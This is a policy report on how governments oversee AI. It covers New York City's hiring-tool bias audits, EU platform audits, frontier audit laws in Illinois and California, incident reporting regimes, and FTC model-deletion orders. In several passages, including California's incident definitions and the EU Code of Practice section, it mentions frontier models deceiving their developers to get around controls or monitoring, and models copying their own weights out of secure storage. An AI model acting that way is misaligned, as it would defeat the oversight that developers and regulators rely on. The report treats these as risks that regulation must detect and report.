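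The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's judgment. Each employer decides whether its own hiring meets this test. Two companies could use the same software, but only one would need an audit if the other's recruiters gave equal weight to an interview. Some employers with no report may not use such software at all.

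Wright and colleagues call this problem "null compliance." Outsiders can count the employers that complied but cannot tell how many of the others were required to. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

The study covered only employers that recruit Cornell graduates, mostly for professional jobs, and took place about four months after enforcement began. The students did not apply for jobs, so they would have missed any notice that an employer sends only to applicants. But a longer search also found few audits. For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) spent hundreds of hours collecting every audit they could find up to November 2024. They found 44 reports containing 116 audits, and found audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies.

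Some employers may have hidden bad results. A single violation of Local Law 144 costs at most $547,500 a year, while a discrimination case can cost much more. In a companion study to *Null Compliance*, several auditors told interviewers that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. They also said that many hiring tools, perhaps most, fall below the four-fifths threshold. Before the students began their search, one employer removed a report that showed ratios below 0.8 for two groups. The employer did not answer the researchers' questions, and it may have stopped using the tool.

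### What the published audits contained

Only nine of the 386 impact ratios that Wright and colleagues collected were below 0.8, whereas Gerchick and colleagues found at least one such ratio in 53% of audits. These results are compatible because the first is a share of ratios and the second is a share of audits. The 13 distinct reports that Wright and colleagues studied contained about 30 ratios each. If low ratios occurred at random at the rate they found, about half of all reports that long would include at least one.

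Missing data makes the ratios much less certain. In 83% of the audits, some applicants had not stated their race or sex, and auditors must leave them out of the calculation. Gerchick and colleagues calculated that if *a* people from a group applied, the tool selected *b* of them, and *x* further applicants are of unknown background, the group's true selection rate could range from *b* / (*a* + *x*) to (*b* + *x*) / (*a* + *x*).

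Suppose that the earlier example had 1,000 male and 1,000 female applicants, plus another 200 who did not state their sex. If all 200 were women and the tool rejected them all, it selected 210 of 1,200 women. Their selection rate would be 17.5%, and the impact ratio would fall from 0.70 to 0.58. If the tool instead selected all 200 of these women, the women's rate would be 34.2%, higher than the men's 30%.

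The researchers acknowledge that these assumptions are extreme. Under them, 70% of the ratios they could check might really have been below 0.8. If the missing applicants instead resembled the known ones in race and sex, 28% were below 0.8.

Other weaknesses came from the data that auditors chose. Auditors may use invented test data when an employer has too few real results, and 16% of the reports used such data. In some of these, the auditor generated the candidates' scores with a random number function, so the results don't show how the tool treats real people. Auditors may also pool data from several employers. A company can then publish an audit that includes data from few or none of its own applicants, even if the company uses a stricter cutoff score than the other employers.

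Auditors applied even the simple formula inconsistently. A ratio can't exceed 1 if the auditor divides by the highest selection rate, but 54% of the audits included at least one that did, usually because auditors disagreed about which groups to count when finding the highest rate. Auditors of frontier AI have to measure things that are much harder to define than a selection rate.

Some audits also appear to have given false assurance. One auditor declared that tools had "passed" its standards, including tools for which most applicants' backgrounds were unknown. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which the auditor reported a failure. A software vendor claimed that its audit had ensured its screening features were free of bias, but the public version did not include the number of applicants in each group.

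Local Law 144 created a market for audits. Gerchick and colleagues counted 11 audit firms, and three of them, Holistic AI, DCI Consulting Group and BABL AI, produced more than half of the reports. Under the law, the firms have mostly compared selection rates. They have also learned how hard it is to audit software when the law binds employers but the vendors that build the tools usually have the training data and can see how the software works. An auditor of a frontier developer would at least be dealing with the company that built the model.

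### How the city enforced the law

The New York State Comptroller examined New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective." DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that DCWP, the city's consumer department, had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. State auditors reviewed the same audits and found at least 17 potential problems.

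The 17 possible violations are unproven, and several could belong to one company. They concerned audit quality, auditor independence, data and methods, and how employers posted the results, according to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. DCWP took the 32 companies' names from publications by Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union, so outside researchers had already done the hardest part of the search.

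Complaints were supposed to lead DCWP to other violations, but it received only two in two years, according to the software vendor STMicro's blog post *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*. State auditors made 12 test calls to the city's 311 hotline, and only three reached the right department. The hotline told one caller to complain to the employer accused of breaking the law.

Few applicants would have known to call in any case, because someone a program rejects does not see how it scored everyone else. A frontier AI regulator that waited for complaints would have a bigger problem, because the public cannot tell when a developer has skipped a test on an unreleased model.

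The city's Office of Technology and Innovation had agreed to give DCWP technical advice, but DCWP did not consult it when deciding whether companies had broken the law. DCWP's reviewers also did not use the department's own enforcement workbook. Having experts in another office is therefore weak evidence that an agency can use their skills, and this applies equally to a frontier office that plans to borrow specialists.

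Sources disagree on whether the law itself kept DCWP from doing more. Wright and colleagues write that the law gives the department no power to start investigations on its own. The Comptroller's office concluded that the department could look for violations without a complaint but rarely did. If the Comptroller is right, a more determined agency could have achieved much more under the same law.

DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and that it relied on complaints because its resources were limited. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised clearer instructions for complainants, better tracking of complaints, regular advice from the technology office, and interviews and product demonstrations during investigations. It declined to study why so few people complain, to set up a process for finding violations without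 complaints, or to fully investigate the potential violations the state auditors had identified. Timko and Schmidt report these answers for DCI Consulting Group, which sells bias audits and would benefit from stricter enforcement.

So far, little public evidence shows that enforcement has improved. In August 2026, Cunningham and Witt still wrote in *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) that compliance could tighten quickly if DCWP carried out the recommendations. The New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) orders a study of how algorithmic tools affect employees but does not change the audits. The research division that DCWP announced in September 2026 could check auditors' statistics if the department gives it that job.

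Cunningham and Witt explain that Connecticut's SB 5 draws on laws such as New York City's Local Law 144 but relies on notices to applicants and employees instead of audits. Its rules on hiring tools start in October 2027. If an applicant sues for discrimination, the court may consider whether the employer tested its tool for bias. Some employers will therefore commission tests, but the law does not guarantee auditors any work.

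### Audits of systemic risk on online platforms

The record of Local Law 144 may reflect the law's weakness more than a problem with audits in general. The EU's Digital Services Act is a useful comparison because its audits of online platforms cover systemic risks, which under the Act include effects on elections, public health and fundamental rights.

Under Article 37 of the Act, platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must pay for an independent audit every year. They have to give the auditor access to relevant data and premises and answer the auditor's questions. The auditor must not have sold the platform related services in the previous 12 months, and the fee must not depend on the result. The auditor must give one of three opinions: positive, positive with comments, or negative. Unless the opinion is fully positive, the platform has a month to set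 out how it will follow the auditor's recommendations or why it will not.

These rules avoid several faults of Local Law 144. The European Commission designates the platforms that need an audit, so everyone knows which reports should exist. Auditors can get data from the company that holds it, and they have to reach a conclusion.

That conclusion is harder to check, though. Anyone can divide 0.21 by 0.30, but an auditor has to judge whether a platform has done enough to protect elections, because there is no agreed measure. Someone auditing a frontier AI developer's precautions against cyberattacks would have the same difficulty.

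The platform also chooses and pays its auditor, as employers do in New York City. Wright and colleagues cite research on air pollution that found both companies and outside auditors reporting false data. Banning fees that depend on the result removes the most direct incentive to please a client, but an auditor may still hope to be hired again next year.

### What an audit of a frontier developer must examine

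In June 2026 Anthropic proposed independent evaluation of advanced AI developers. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), an analysis for California legislators, describes the proposal's terms. The evaluator would see the developer's latest risk report without redactions, have access to the developer's most capable models and be able to question the company about risks and safeguards. The evaluator would then publish a review of whether the report's reasoning was sound and the redactions justified, and state any disagreement with the company's risk assessment. The evaluator would have to protect trade secrets but could otherwise publish its criticisms.

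The same month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that qualified outside testers examine models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. Anthropic would have to follow these rules, so it has an interest in how legislators write them. Still, the proposed access goes far beyond what a bias auditor gets.

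The table compares a bias audit with a full audit of a frontier developer. The last column combines Anthropic's list with what the work would require.

| Subject | Bias audit under Local Law 144 | Audit of a frontier developer | Access the frontier auditor needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Selection or scoring rates by sex and race | Whether a model could carry out or assist a serious attack | The most capable models, including versions that do not refuse |
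| Safeguards | Not covered | Whether users can get around refusals and monitoring | The public version and details of its protections |
| Security | Not covered | Whether an intruder or employee could steal the model's weights | Security staff, system records and test results |
| Internal use | The tool's results in hiring, possibly pooled with other employers' | What the developer lets its own models do, and who supervises them | Records of internal use and incidents |
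| Governance | Not covered | Whether the company follows its safety rules, and who can stop a release | Unredacted risk reports and interviews with managers |

A bias auditor can do most of the job with a spreadsheet of past decisions, while an auditor of frontier models has to run the model or supervise someone who does, often before any customer has used it.

Some good auditing habits do carry over, such as suspicion of incomplete data. Suppose a developer says it tested a model on 100 attack scenarios but hands over only 80 results, and the model succeeded in four of those. By the method Gerchick and colleagues used for missing applicants, the success rate across all 100 could be anywhere from 4% to 24%. An auditor experienced with hiring data would know to ask for the other 20 results, but a security specialist would have to judge whether the four successes were dangerous.

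### The audit in Illinois's SB 315

Illinois will be the first state to require audits of frontier developers. Large frontier developers must hire an independent auditor every year, starting on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after they first qualify as large frontier developers, whichever is later. According to the law firm Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), the auditor checks the company's compliance with the law and assesses its internal controls. The auditor gets access to all materials reasonably necessary for the work.

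According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the audit report must state whether the developer has substantially complied, describe any material deviations and assess the developer's internal controls in detail. It must also describe the audit's methods, name the people who carried it out and disclose their conflicts of interest. The Attorney General and the state emergency agency can obtain the full report, while the public gets a high-level summary.

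The audit required by SB 315 is mostly an audit of governance. It will also touch on security, safeguards and internal use, because developers must address these in their safety frameworks and then follow those frameworks. But the audit provisions do not require the auditor to test whether a model can break into a hospital's network. A company could follow an unambitious framework perfectly and receive a good report while its model remained dangerous. SB 315 shares a weakness with Local Law 144, since neither sets a level of risk at which an AI system fails.

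Congress has considered a stricter approach. Under the draft Great American AI Act of June 2026, a licensed outside organization would have assessed twice a year whether a developer's framework was adequate and whether the developer followed it.

SB 315 avoids null compliance. Its thresholds do not depend on how customers use a model, and only a few companies are large enough to meet them, so state officials can easily tell if one has skipped an audit.

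The audit requirement in Illinois's SB 315 seems to draw little from hiring law. The bill's main models were SB 53 and the RAISE Act, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Neither requires audits, but earlier drafts of both did. The clause dropped from SB 53 would have required large developers to hire an auditor every year to check whether they followed their own safety protocols. It would have given the auditor access to any materials reasonably necessary and sent the results to the Attorney General, much as SB 315 does.

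SB 315 also requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards," a phrase from financial auditing. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes SB 315's audits as part of a trend that includes the Digital Services Act and a South Carolina law on online services for children. A law on present harms may therefore have helped make outside audits a familiar demand. But the closest matches to the Illinois text are drafts of other frontier laws, which is better evidence that its audit rules developed separately from present-harm laws than that they grew out of them.

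### California's rules for auditors

California has taken a different route by regulating auditors before it requires any AI company to hire one. As of July 2026, it had not enacted any independent audit requirement for AI. Legislators removed audit clauses from SB 53, a law on catastrophic risk, and SB 243, a law on companion chatbots, before passing them. They also removed audit requirements from a pending bill on bias in health care. Audit proposals about present harms therefore fared no better than those about catastrophic risk.

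Business groups, including the California Chamber of Commerce, opposed AB 1405, a bill on AI auditors, arguing that these auditors had no common standards, no credentials and no professional body to punish misconduct, and that an auditing industry was "virtually non-existent." These groups have often opposed new duties on their members, but the studies of Local Law 144 support their claim about standards, because auditors in those studies could not agree on how to calculate impact ratios.

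Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 1405 and a companion bill, SB 813, on September 9, 2026. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the Government Operations Agency must set up a public registry of AI auditors by January 1, 2029. From that date, nobody may sell a covered AI audit in California without registering. Anyone can report misconduct by a registered auditor, and the agency can investigate, remove the auditor from the registry and refer the case to the Attorney General.

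The history of AB 1405 shows some influence from present-harm regulation. The official summary of an earlier version referred to California's definition of an automated decision system, meaning software whose score or recommendation helps people make decisions or replaces their judgment. Local Law 144 defines hiring tools in similar terms. The summary of the final version refers to SB 53 instead. Legislators thus took a bill first written with decision software in mind and adapted it to account for frontier models too. However, California had no experience enforcing an AI audit law, so they were reusing a draft rather than applying lessons from enforcement.

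AB 1405 also became weaker as it was revised. An earlier version barred auditors from taking a job with a company within 12 months of auditing it. The final version bars them from seeking or accepting such a job only during the audit. It also requires them to turn down an audit if a financial or personal interest would reasonably be expected to impair their independence. A lead auditor who hopes to join a frontier developer could therefore apply as soon as the audit ends.

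SB 813 creates a higher status, "independent verification organization," for auditors with expertise in AI risk. By January 1, 2028, the agency must publish criteria for choosing these organizations, including technical skill and freedom from control by the companies they assess. They may charge market rates, but their pay may not depend on their findings. An earlier version would have set up a state commission to write safety standards that auditors could measure AI systems against, but the final law has no such commission (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026).

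The law also does not require anyone to use these organizations. A developer might use one to reassure customers or to prepare for a lawsuit, because the law makes an audit under recognized standards relevant evidence in a case about harm from AI. The audit is not conclusive, so a developer that passed one can still lose, which is a sensible protection against false assurance, at least in court.

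AB 1405 and SB 813 both borrow more from accountancy than from hiring rules. AB 1405 exempts licensed accountants who meet certain conditions from some of its reporting and independence rules, and the state's Board of Accountancy investigates complaints about them. Under SB 813, the agency must align its criteria with existing audit standards where practicable. Accountants are used to checking whether a company's controls work as it claims, which is close to what SB 315 requires, but they would need help to judge whether a test for dangerous capabilities was any good.

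The two California laws could still extend auditing from present harms to frontier models. SB 813 defines a covered AI audit as a check of the controls a company needs to comply with state law, and it doesn't specify any particular use of AI. If California later required audits of both hiring tools and frontier developers, one set of rules could govern both kinds of audit, and the same firm could conduct them with different specialists. SB 813 also lets the agency accept reports that auditors wrote to meet similar requirements elsewhere, possibly including Illinois.

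Illinois's first audits are due in 2028, up to a year before California's registry has to open, although a state order of September 2026 is meant to speed up both California laws. Illinois will therefore probably provide the first evidence of who audits frontier developers. Each Illinois report must name the people who worked on it, so state officials will be able to see whether any of them came from firms such as Holistic AI or BABL AI, and which parts of the audit they did.

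## What incident reporting systems record and miss

An audit checks an AI system at a set time, so officials also need a way to learn about failures that happen in between. Incident reports can tell them, but collecting reports does not by itself give a government institutional capacity. Five things have to happen:

1. Someone notices that something went wrong and that an AI system was involved.
2. That person or company has a duty to report it, or at least a good reason to.
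3. The report contains the same kinds of information as other reports, so officials can compare them.
4. Someone investigates the cause.
5. A company changes its product, or a regulator changes a rule or imposes a penalty.

If any step fails, the rest of the process stops. Even excellent investigators cannot act on an incident they never hear about, and an office without staff to read reports gains little from receiving thousands of them.

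### How crash reports led to a recall

Since 2021 the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, has required companies to report certain crashes of vehicles with automated driving features. In May 2024 it began investigating the robotaxis of Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, after 22 reports of collisions and apparent traffic violations. Some of the cars had hit gates and chains. In May 2025 Waymo recalled 1,212 vehicles because their software could cause such collisions.

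NHTSA's reporting order covered minor crashes of driverless cars as well as serious ones. A rule limited to crashes with injuries would have missed the pattern of collisions with barriers, because nobody was reported hurt in them.

Another case shows why officials have to check what companies send them. In October 2023 a robotaxi operated by Cruise, then part of General Motors, hit a pedestrian in San Francisco after another car had thrown her into its path, and the robotaxi then dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise left the dragging out of its reports to NHTSA, so they described a collision that another driver had started but not the robotaxi's own dangerous behavior. In 2024 Cruise agreed to pay a $1.5 million civil penalty over the omission.

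### Who has to report, and when

The people who run voluntary collections cannot require anyone to give them information. The AI Incident Database accepts submissions from anyone, and its editors decide what to include. The AI Incidents Monitor of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, uses software to find incidents in news articles. The table compares these collections with mandatory systems for present harms and for frontier AI.

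| System | Who reports | What counts | Deadline | Who sees the reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Anyone | Alleged harm or near harm involving an AI system | None | The public |
| OECD AI Incidents Monitor | Nobody; software searches the news | Harm, and hazards that could lead to harm | None | The public |
| US crash reports for automated vehicles | Manufacturers and operators | Crashes in which automation was on shortly before impact, above a set severity | Five days for severe crashes since June 2025; monthly for minor crashes of driverless cars | The public, with redactions |
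| US medical device reports, including AI devices | Manufacturers, importers and hospitals | Deaths, serious injuries, and malfunctions that could cause either if repeated | Usually 30 days for manufacturers; five working days in urgent cases | The public, with redactions |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | Serious incidents | 15 days; 10 for a death; two for disrupted infrastructure or a widespread infringement | National authorities and the Commission |
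| SB 53, California | Frontier developers; the public may also report | Critical safety incidents | 15 days; 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | State officials; an annual summary from 2027 |
| RAISE Act, New York | Frontier developers; the public may also report | Critical safety incidents | 72 hours; 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | State officials; an annual summary from 2028 |
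| EU AI Act, Article 55, with the Code of Practice | Providers of models with systemic risk | Serious incidents, including theft of model weights | Two to 15 days, depending on the harm | The AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities |

The EU AI Act defines a "serious incident" as an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment (DLA Piper, 2025). DLA Piper adds that industry has criticized many of the terms as vague.

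According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, incident reporting is among the high-risk rules that EU lawmakers have postponed, so most providers do not yet have to report under Article 73. The AI Office will eventually receive serious incident reports from companies that build an AI system on their own general-purpose model, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The same office supervises frontier models, so it could see both a developer's everyday failures and its most dangerous ones.

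### What California calls a critical safety incident

State of California's *California SB 53* (2025) defines a critical safety incident as any of four events:

- someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury;
- a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury;
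- a frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

A developer must report theft of the weights only if someone also dies or is hurt. Deception is the only one of these events that a developer must report before any harm occurs, and it does not count if it happened during a test designed to provoke it.

A developer has 15 days from discovering an incident to report it to the Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. New York's RAISE Act uses the same definition but allows only 72 hours for ordinary reports. New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026) starts the 72 hours when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or has enough facts to reasonably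 believe one has, so a company can't postpone its report just by delaying a formal conclusion.

New York's definition used to be broader. According to PYMNTS, a business news site, the act's earlier text would have required developers to report events including theft of model weights, critical control failures and autonomous behavior that no user requested. When New York adopted California's wording, it dropped the requirement to report stolen weights even if no one had been hurt.

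The European rules are broader. Article 55 requires providers to report serious incidents "without undue delay," and the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) adds specific deadlines. Companies that sign it have two days to report disrupted critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. The five-day rule expressly covers theft of model weights, whether by an intruder or by the model copying itself out of secure storage.

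### How incidents disappear before anyone counts them

*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) compares the path into a public database to a funnel with six stages. The harm must be detectable, someone must recognize that AI caused it, a record must survive, and that record must reach a person who reports it. The database must then pick up the report, and the report must fit its definition of an incident. The paper warns that biases at these stages multiply. If 70% of the incidents reaching each stage passed it, for example, the database would contain only about 12% of all incidents.

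The incidents that reporting systems record are a biased sample. A chatbot's shocking answer in English is very likely to be included if its maker apologizes in public, while a program that ranks some job applicants too low without drawing attention is much less likely to be.

The same bias affects comparisons between companies. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) matched 1,901 AI incidents with the risks that companies disclosed to the US Securities and Exchange Commission. It warns that incident databases rely on the media, miss unreported incidents, and overrepresent large, English-speaking companies. OpenAI was not in the sample because it does not file such disclosures, but it was linked to more incidents than any sampled company except Alphabet. That count may reflect how closely journalists follow OpenAI as much as how safe its products are.

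Even when databases include an incident, their entries often lack the details an investigator needs. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) found that the AI Incident Database, the OECD monitor and a third collection did not contain activity logs, details of the system, or information about the tools an agent could use. A news story may report that an agent deleted a company's files, but without the logs outsiders cannot tell whether it misunderstood an instruction, followed a malicious one or had access it should not have had.

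Mandatory reports have gaps too. Boris Babic and colleagues examined US reports on about 950 medical devices with AI functions that the FDA authorized from 2010 through 2023. They judged the reporting system insufficient for assessing whether such devices are safe and effective. The system was designed for devices that break or injure a patient. It is poorly suited to a diagnostic program that gradually becomes less accurate as the hospital's patients change, because there may be no single event that prompts a report.

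Different forms also make reports hard to combine. According to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026), the European Commission's form for high-risk systems identifies the product by its EU database number, its serial or batch number, and its software version. A researcher can use these details to find every copy of a faulty medical scanner. They are less useful for a chatbot, whose answer may depend on the conversation so far and on hidden instructions from the company that runs it. The paper also says it is unsettled which fields should be mandatory, because when a company first reports an incident, it may not know how many people it harmed.

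### Why counts are not rates

In June 2022 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) published its first ten months of crash data on driver-assistance systems. Tesla accounted for 273 of the 392 crashes, or 70%. But NHTSA did not know how far each company's cars had driven with the system on, so it could not tell from the figures whose system was more dangerous. Tesla also collects data from its cars remotely, so it learns about crashes that other manufacturers might never discover, and a company that detects more of its crashes can look less safe in such data.

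The number of reports depends on three things:

reports = uses × harms per use × share of harms reported

Suppose people use a chatbot a million times in one year, one use in 10,000 causes harm, and people report 10% of the harms to a database. The chatbot causes 100 harms, and the database receives 10 reports. The next year, people use it four million times, one use in 20,000 causes harm, and people report 20% of the harms. The chatbot now causes 200 harms, and the database receives 40 reports. The number of reports has quadrupled even though each use is half as likely to cause harm.

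An agency would need to know how often people use a system and how many incidents go unreported to calculate an incident rate. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) recommends standardized disclosure and suggests recording details such as a model's size and whether anyone audited the system before release. These details would help officials see which precautions are associated with fewer incidents, but officials would still need to know how many audited systems had no incidents.

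Officials also can't easily estimate the risk of rare disasters from incident records. Suppose several frontier developers have operated for a combined 20 years without a theft of model weights. If each developer had a 14% chance of losing its weights in any given year, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing no thefts. The lack of thefts would rule out very high risks but not risks that most people would consider alarming. Officials would learn much more from failed break-ins if companies had to report them.

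### Three events and the systems that would record them

In the first event, an employer's hiring software, which runs on a frontier model, unlawfully rejects qualified women. In the second, a general-purpose chatbot encourages a teenager to harm himself, and he is seriously injured. In the third, an intruder copies a frontier model's weights, but nobody is hurt. The table's entries apply if the products are available in both the EU and the United States and the model's developer has signed the Code of Practice.

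| System | Biased hiring tool | Chatbot encourages self-harm | Weights stolen, no injury |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database and OECD monitor | Only if it becomes public | Probably, if the family sues or speaks to reporters | Only if the theft becomes public |
| US crash reports | No | No | No |
| US medical device reports | No | Only if the chatbot is a medical device | No |
| Article 73 | Yes, once the duty applies, if the tool is covered | Usually no, because general conversation is not a high-risk use | No |
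| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | No | Almost certainly not | No |
| Code of Practice | Yes, if the developer learns that its model contributed | Yes, within 15 days | Yes, within five days |

Article 73 fits the hiring tool best, because hiring is on the Act's high-risk list and discrimination can breach EU law on fundamental rights. However, Orrick explains that tools on the market before December 2, 2027 will be covered only if someone substantially modifies them after that date. An employer that sees only its own results may also miss a pattern of discrimination.

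The American frontier laws probably don't cover the teenager's case, even though someone is injured and a frontier model is involved. They count bodily injury only if it results from tampering with or theft of the model's weights, a loss of control, or a catastrophic risk, and the threshold for catastrophic risk is far higher than one injury. SB 53 does not define loss of control, but applying the term to a chatbot replying to its user would be a stretch. From July 2027 another California law, SB 243, will require operators of companion chatbots to report annually how often they referred users to crisis services. Those reports may show how common the problem is, but officials won't learn from them what happened to this teenager.

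The theft of model weights matters most for catastrophic risk, because a thief could remove the model's safeguards and use it months later. In California and New York, the developer would have to report the theft only after someone had been hurt. By then, officials would have lost time they could have used to warn likely targets or help trace the thief.

The Code's five-day rule covers the theft, but the Code is voluntary, and the AI Act's definition of a serious incident does not mention stolen weights. A provider that had not signed the Code could argue that it had nothing to report until the theft led to one of the harms the Act lists. The AI Office could reply that losing a valuable model is itself serious harm to property. Putting the Code's wording into the law would be better.

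If the developer keeps quiet, an employee may be the only person who can tell the authorities. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* describes an AI Office tool that lets people who work with model providers report anonymously and answer follow-up questions. Members of the public have a separate complaints tool, but they must identify themselves and can't use it to complain about a model provider's duties.

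### What carries over to frontier oversight

The Code takes most of its reporting deadlines for frontier AI from rules on present harms. The EU's 2017 regulation on medical devices gives manufacturers 15 days to report most serious incidents, 10 days for a death and two days for a serious threat to public health. Article 73 uses the same three periods for high-risk AI, and the Code applies them to frontier models. The Code's drafters had to add a five-day deadline for cybersecurity breaches. It is the only one that covers the theft of model weights when nobody is hurt, which is the danger that matters most here.

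Reusing the deadlines probably saved little time, since a committee could choose new ones quickly. The questions on the form may be more useful, because almost any investigation needs the dates, the victims, the chain of events and the company's response. The Code also asks for the inputs to the model, the outputs that led to the incident and any safeguards that failed. California's form is only required to ask for the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description and whether the incident involved internal use of the model. An investigator could start work from the European report, but a Californian official would probably have to ask for more information first.

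Confidentiality rules transfer well, and the case for keeping frontier reports secret is stronger than it is for crash reports. A detailed account of how a thief got past a developer's security could help another thief. California and New York both exempt incident reports from their public records laws and let officials share them with other parts of government. But outsiders can't check the officials' work the way researchers and state auditors did with New York City's hiring law. Annual summaries may not help much, because the laws cover so few companies that officials may have to leave out most details to keep the companies anonymous.

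Investigators can also reuse methods for preserving and checking evidence. Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires a provider to investigate a serious incident without delay and to tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect later analysis of the causes. The national authority then has seven days to take appropriate measures. A frontier regulator could copy the rule on alterations almost unchanged, since a developer that retrains a model after an incident may destroy the best evidence of what went wrong. SB 53's reporting rules contain no such restriction.

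Technical judgment transfers less easily from other fields. An experienced crash investigator would know to compare a company's report with the video, as the Cruise case required, but would need help to read an AI agent's logs and decide whether the agent had evaded its controls. LawAI says in *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* that California's emergency office and Attorney General both need access to specialized expertise to evaluate critical safety incidents.

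Reporting thresholds based on injury should not carry over to catastrophic AI risk, but regulating present harms does not inevitably produce them. The FDA has long required reports of medical device malfunctions that hurt nobody but could if they happened again. California's frontier AI law is narrower in this respect. Legislators could have borrowed the FDA's test and required reports of any security or control failure likely to cause serious harm if it recurred.

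Near misses remain the largest gap. The Code defines a near miss as a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but did not. It asks companies to report patterns of near misses only when they may be connected to a serious incident that did happen. Apart from the deception clause in SB 53 and the RAISE Act, none of the reporting systems for frontier AI clearly requires companies to report a near miss by itself, and none has a confidential channel like the one pilots use to report their own mistakes. Some developers now want broader duties. According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, OpenAI asked the state in August 2026 to require monitoring of models in training or evaluation for conduct that could get past another organization's security and expose its confidential information, whether or not anyone is injured.

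## What enforcement cases have established

Once a serious failure comes to light, a regulator can bring a case against the company responsible. Besides punishing the company, the case may establish a legal rule that applies to others, test a remedy, give investigators experience with AI companies, and deter future violations. Few cases do all four. A regulator that loses in court may still have learned how to read a developer's training records, and a settlement may produce a useful remedy without answering any legal question.

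In a disputed case, a judge decides which facts matter and explains why. If an appeals court agrees, the courts below it must follow its reasoning. A company that settles usually accepts an order without admitting that it broke the law, so no judge rules on the regulator's legal theory, and the order binds only that company. The law professors Daniel Solove and Woodrow Hartzog argued in 2014 that the US Federal Trade Commission's (FTC's) privacy settlements nevertheless work much like case law, because lawyers study them and warn other clients against the same conduct. But the settlements' influence depends on companies expecting the agency to keep its views.

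The FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first unfair or deceptive practice, but once a settlement puts it under an order, the company can owe more than $50,000 for each violation of that order.

### Orders to delete models

The FTC first ordered a company to destroy algorithms in 2019, in its case against Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had harvested data from Facebook users. The consultancy was bankrupt and did not contest the case. The FTC then obtained similar orders in settlements with three companies that were still operating.

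| Company and year | Conduct the FTC alleged | Legal basis | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everalbum, 2021 | Its photo app implied that face recognition was off unless users turned it on, but for most users it was on by default. The company trained face recognition on their photos and kept photos from closed accounts. | Deception | Delete the photos from closed accounts, face data taken without consent, and models developed with users' photos |
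| WW International (formerly Weight Watchers), 2022 | Its weight-loss app for children collected data from under-13s without proper parental consent. | Children's Online Privacy Protection Act | Pay $1.5 million; delete the children's data and any models built from it |
| Rite Aid, 2023 | The drugstore chain used face recognition to spot suspected shoplifters without reasonable checks on accuracy, and staff followed or accused innocent customers. | Unfairness, and breach of an earlier FTC order | No face recognition for surveillance for five years; delete the images and models built from them |

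Rite Aid is the most relevant case for frontier oversight because it was mainly about safety precautions. The FTC said the company had failed to test the system before using it, used low-quality images and failed to train its staff properly. A regulator could similarly argue that it is unfair to release an AI agent without testing it. But Rite Aid's system had injured identifiable customers, and many of the dangers that concern frontier regulators have not injured anyone yet.

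Deletion has also had an easy test so far. Everalbum had to confirm in a sworn statement that it had deleted the models, but its successor, Paravision, said its newest model did not use the app users' photos. None of the three companies asked a court to decide whether the FTC could require deletion.

A frontier developer probably would. Suppose it trained a model on 15 trillion tokens, the fragments of text that language models process, and obtained 0.1% of them unlawfully. The training run may have cost hundreds of millions of dollars, so a judge might reasonably prefer a fine, or an order to leave the data out next time, to deleting the model. The European Data Protection Board, which coordinates national privacy authorities, said in December 2024 that those authorities could also order a company to erase a model trained on unlawfully processed data if milder measures were not enough.

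The order would also be harder to carry out. The developer might have stored copies of the weights with several cloud providers, and customers might have built their own versions. Officials would need to decide whether the order covered smaller models trained on the large model's answers. If the developer had published the weights, or a thief had taken them, officials could not recover every copy.

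The main difficulty is that deletion is meant to stop a company from profiting from data it should not have had, so these cases give no basis for deleting a model because of what it can do. A model can be extremely good at hacking even if its developer obtained all the data lawfully. A company that deleted a dangerous model over a privacy violation could also train an equally dangerous one on lawfully obtained data, in which case deletion might delay a catastrophe by the time it takes to train the replacement.

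### Italy's ban on ChatGPT and the fine that followed

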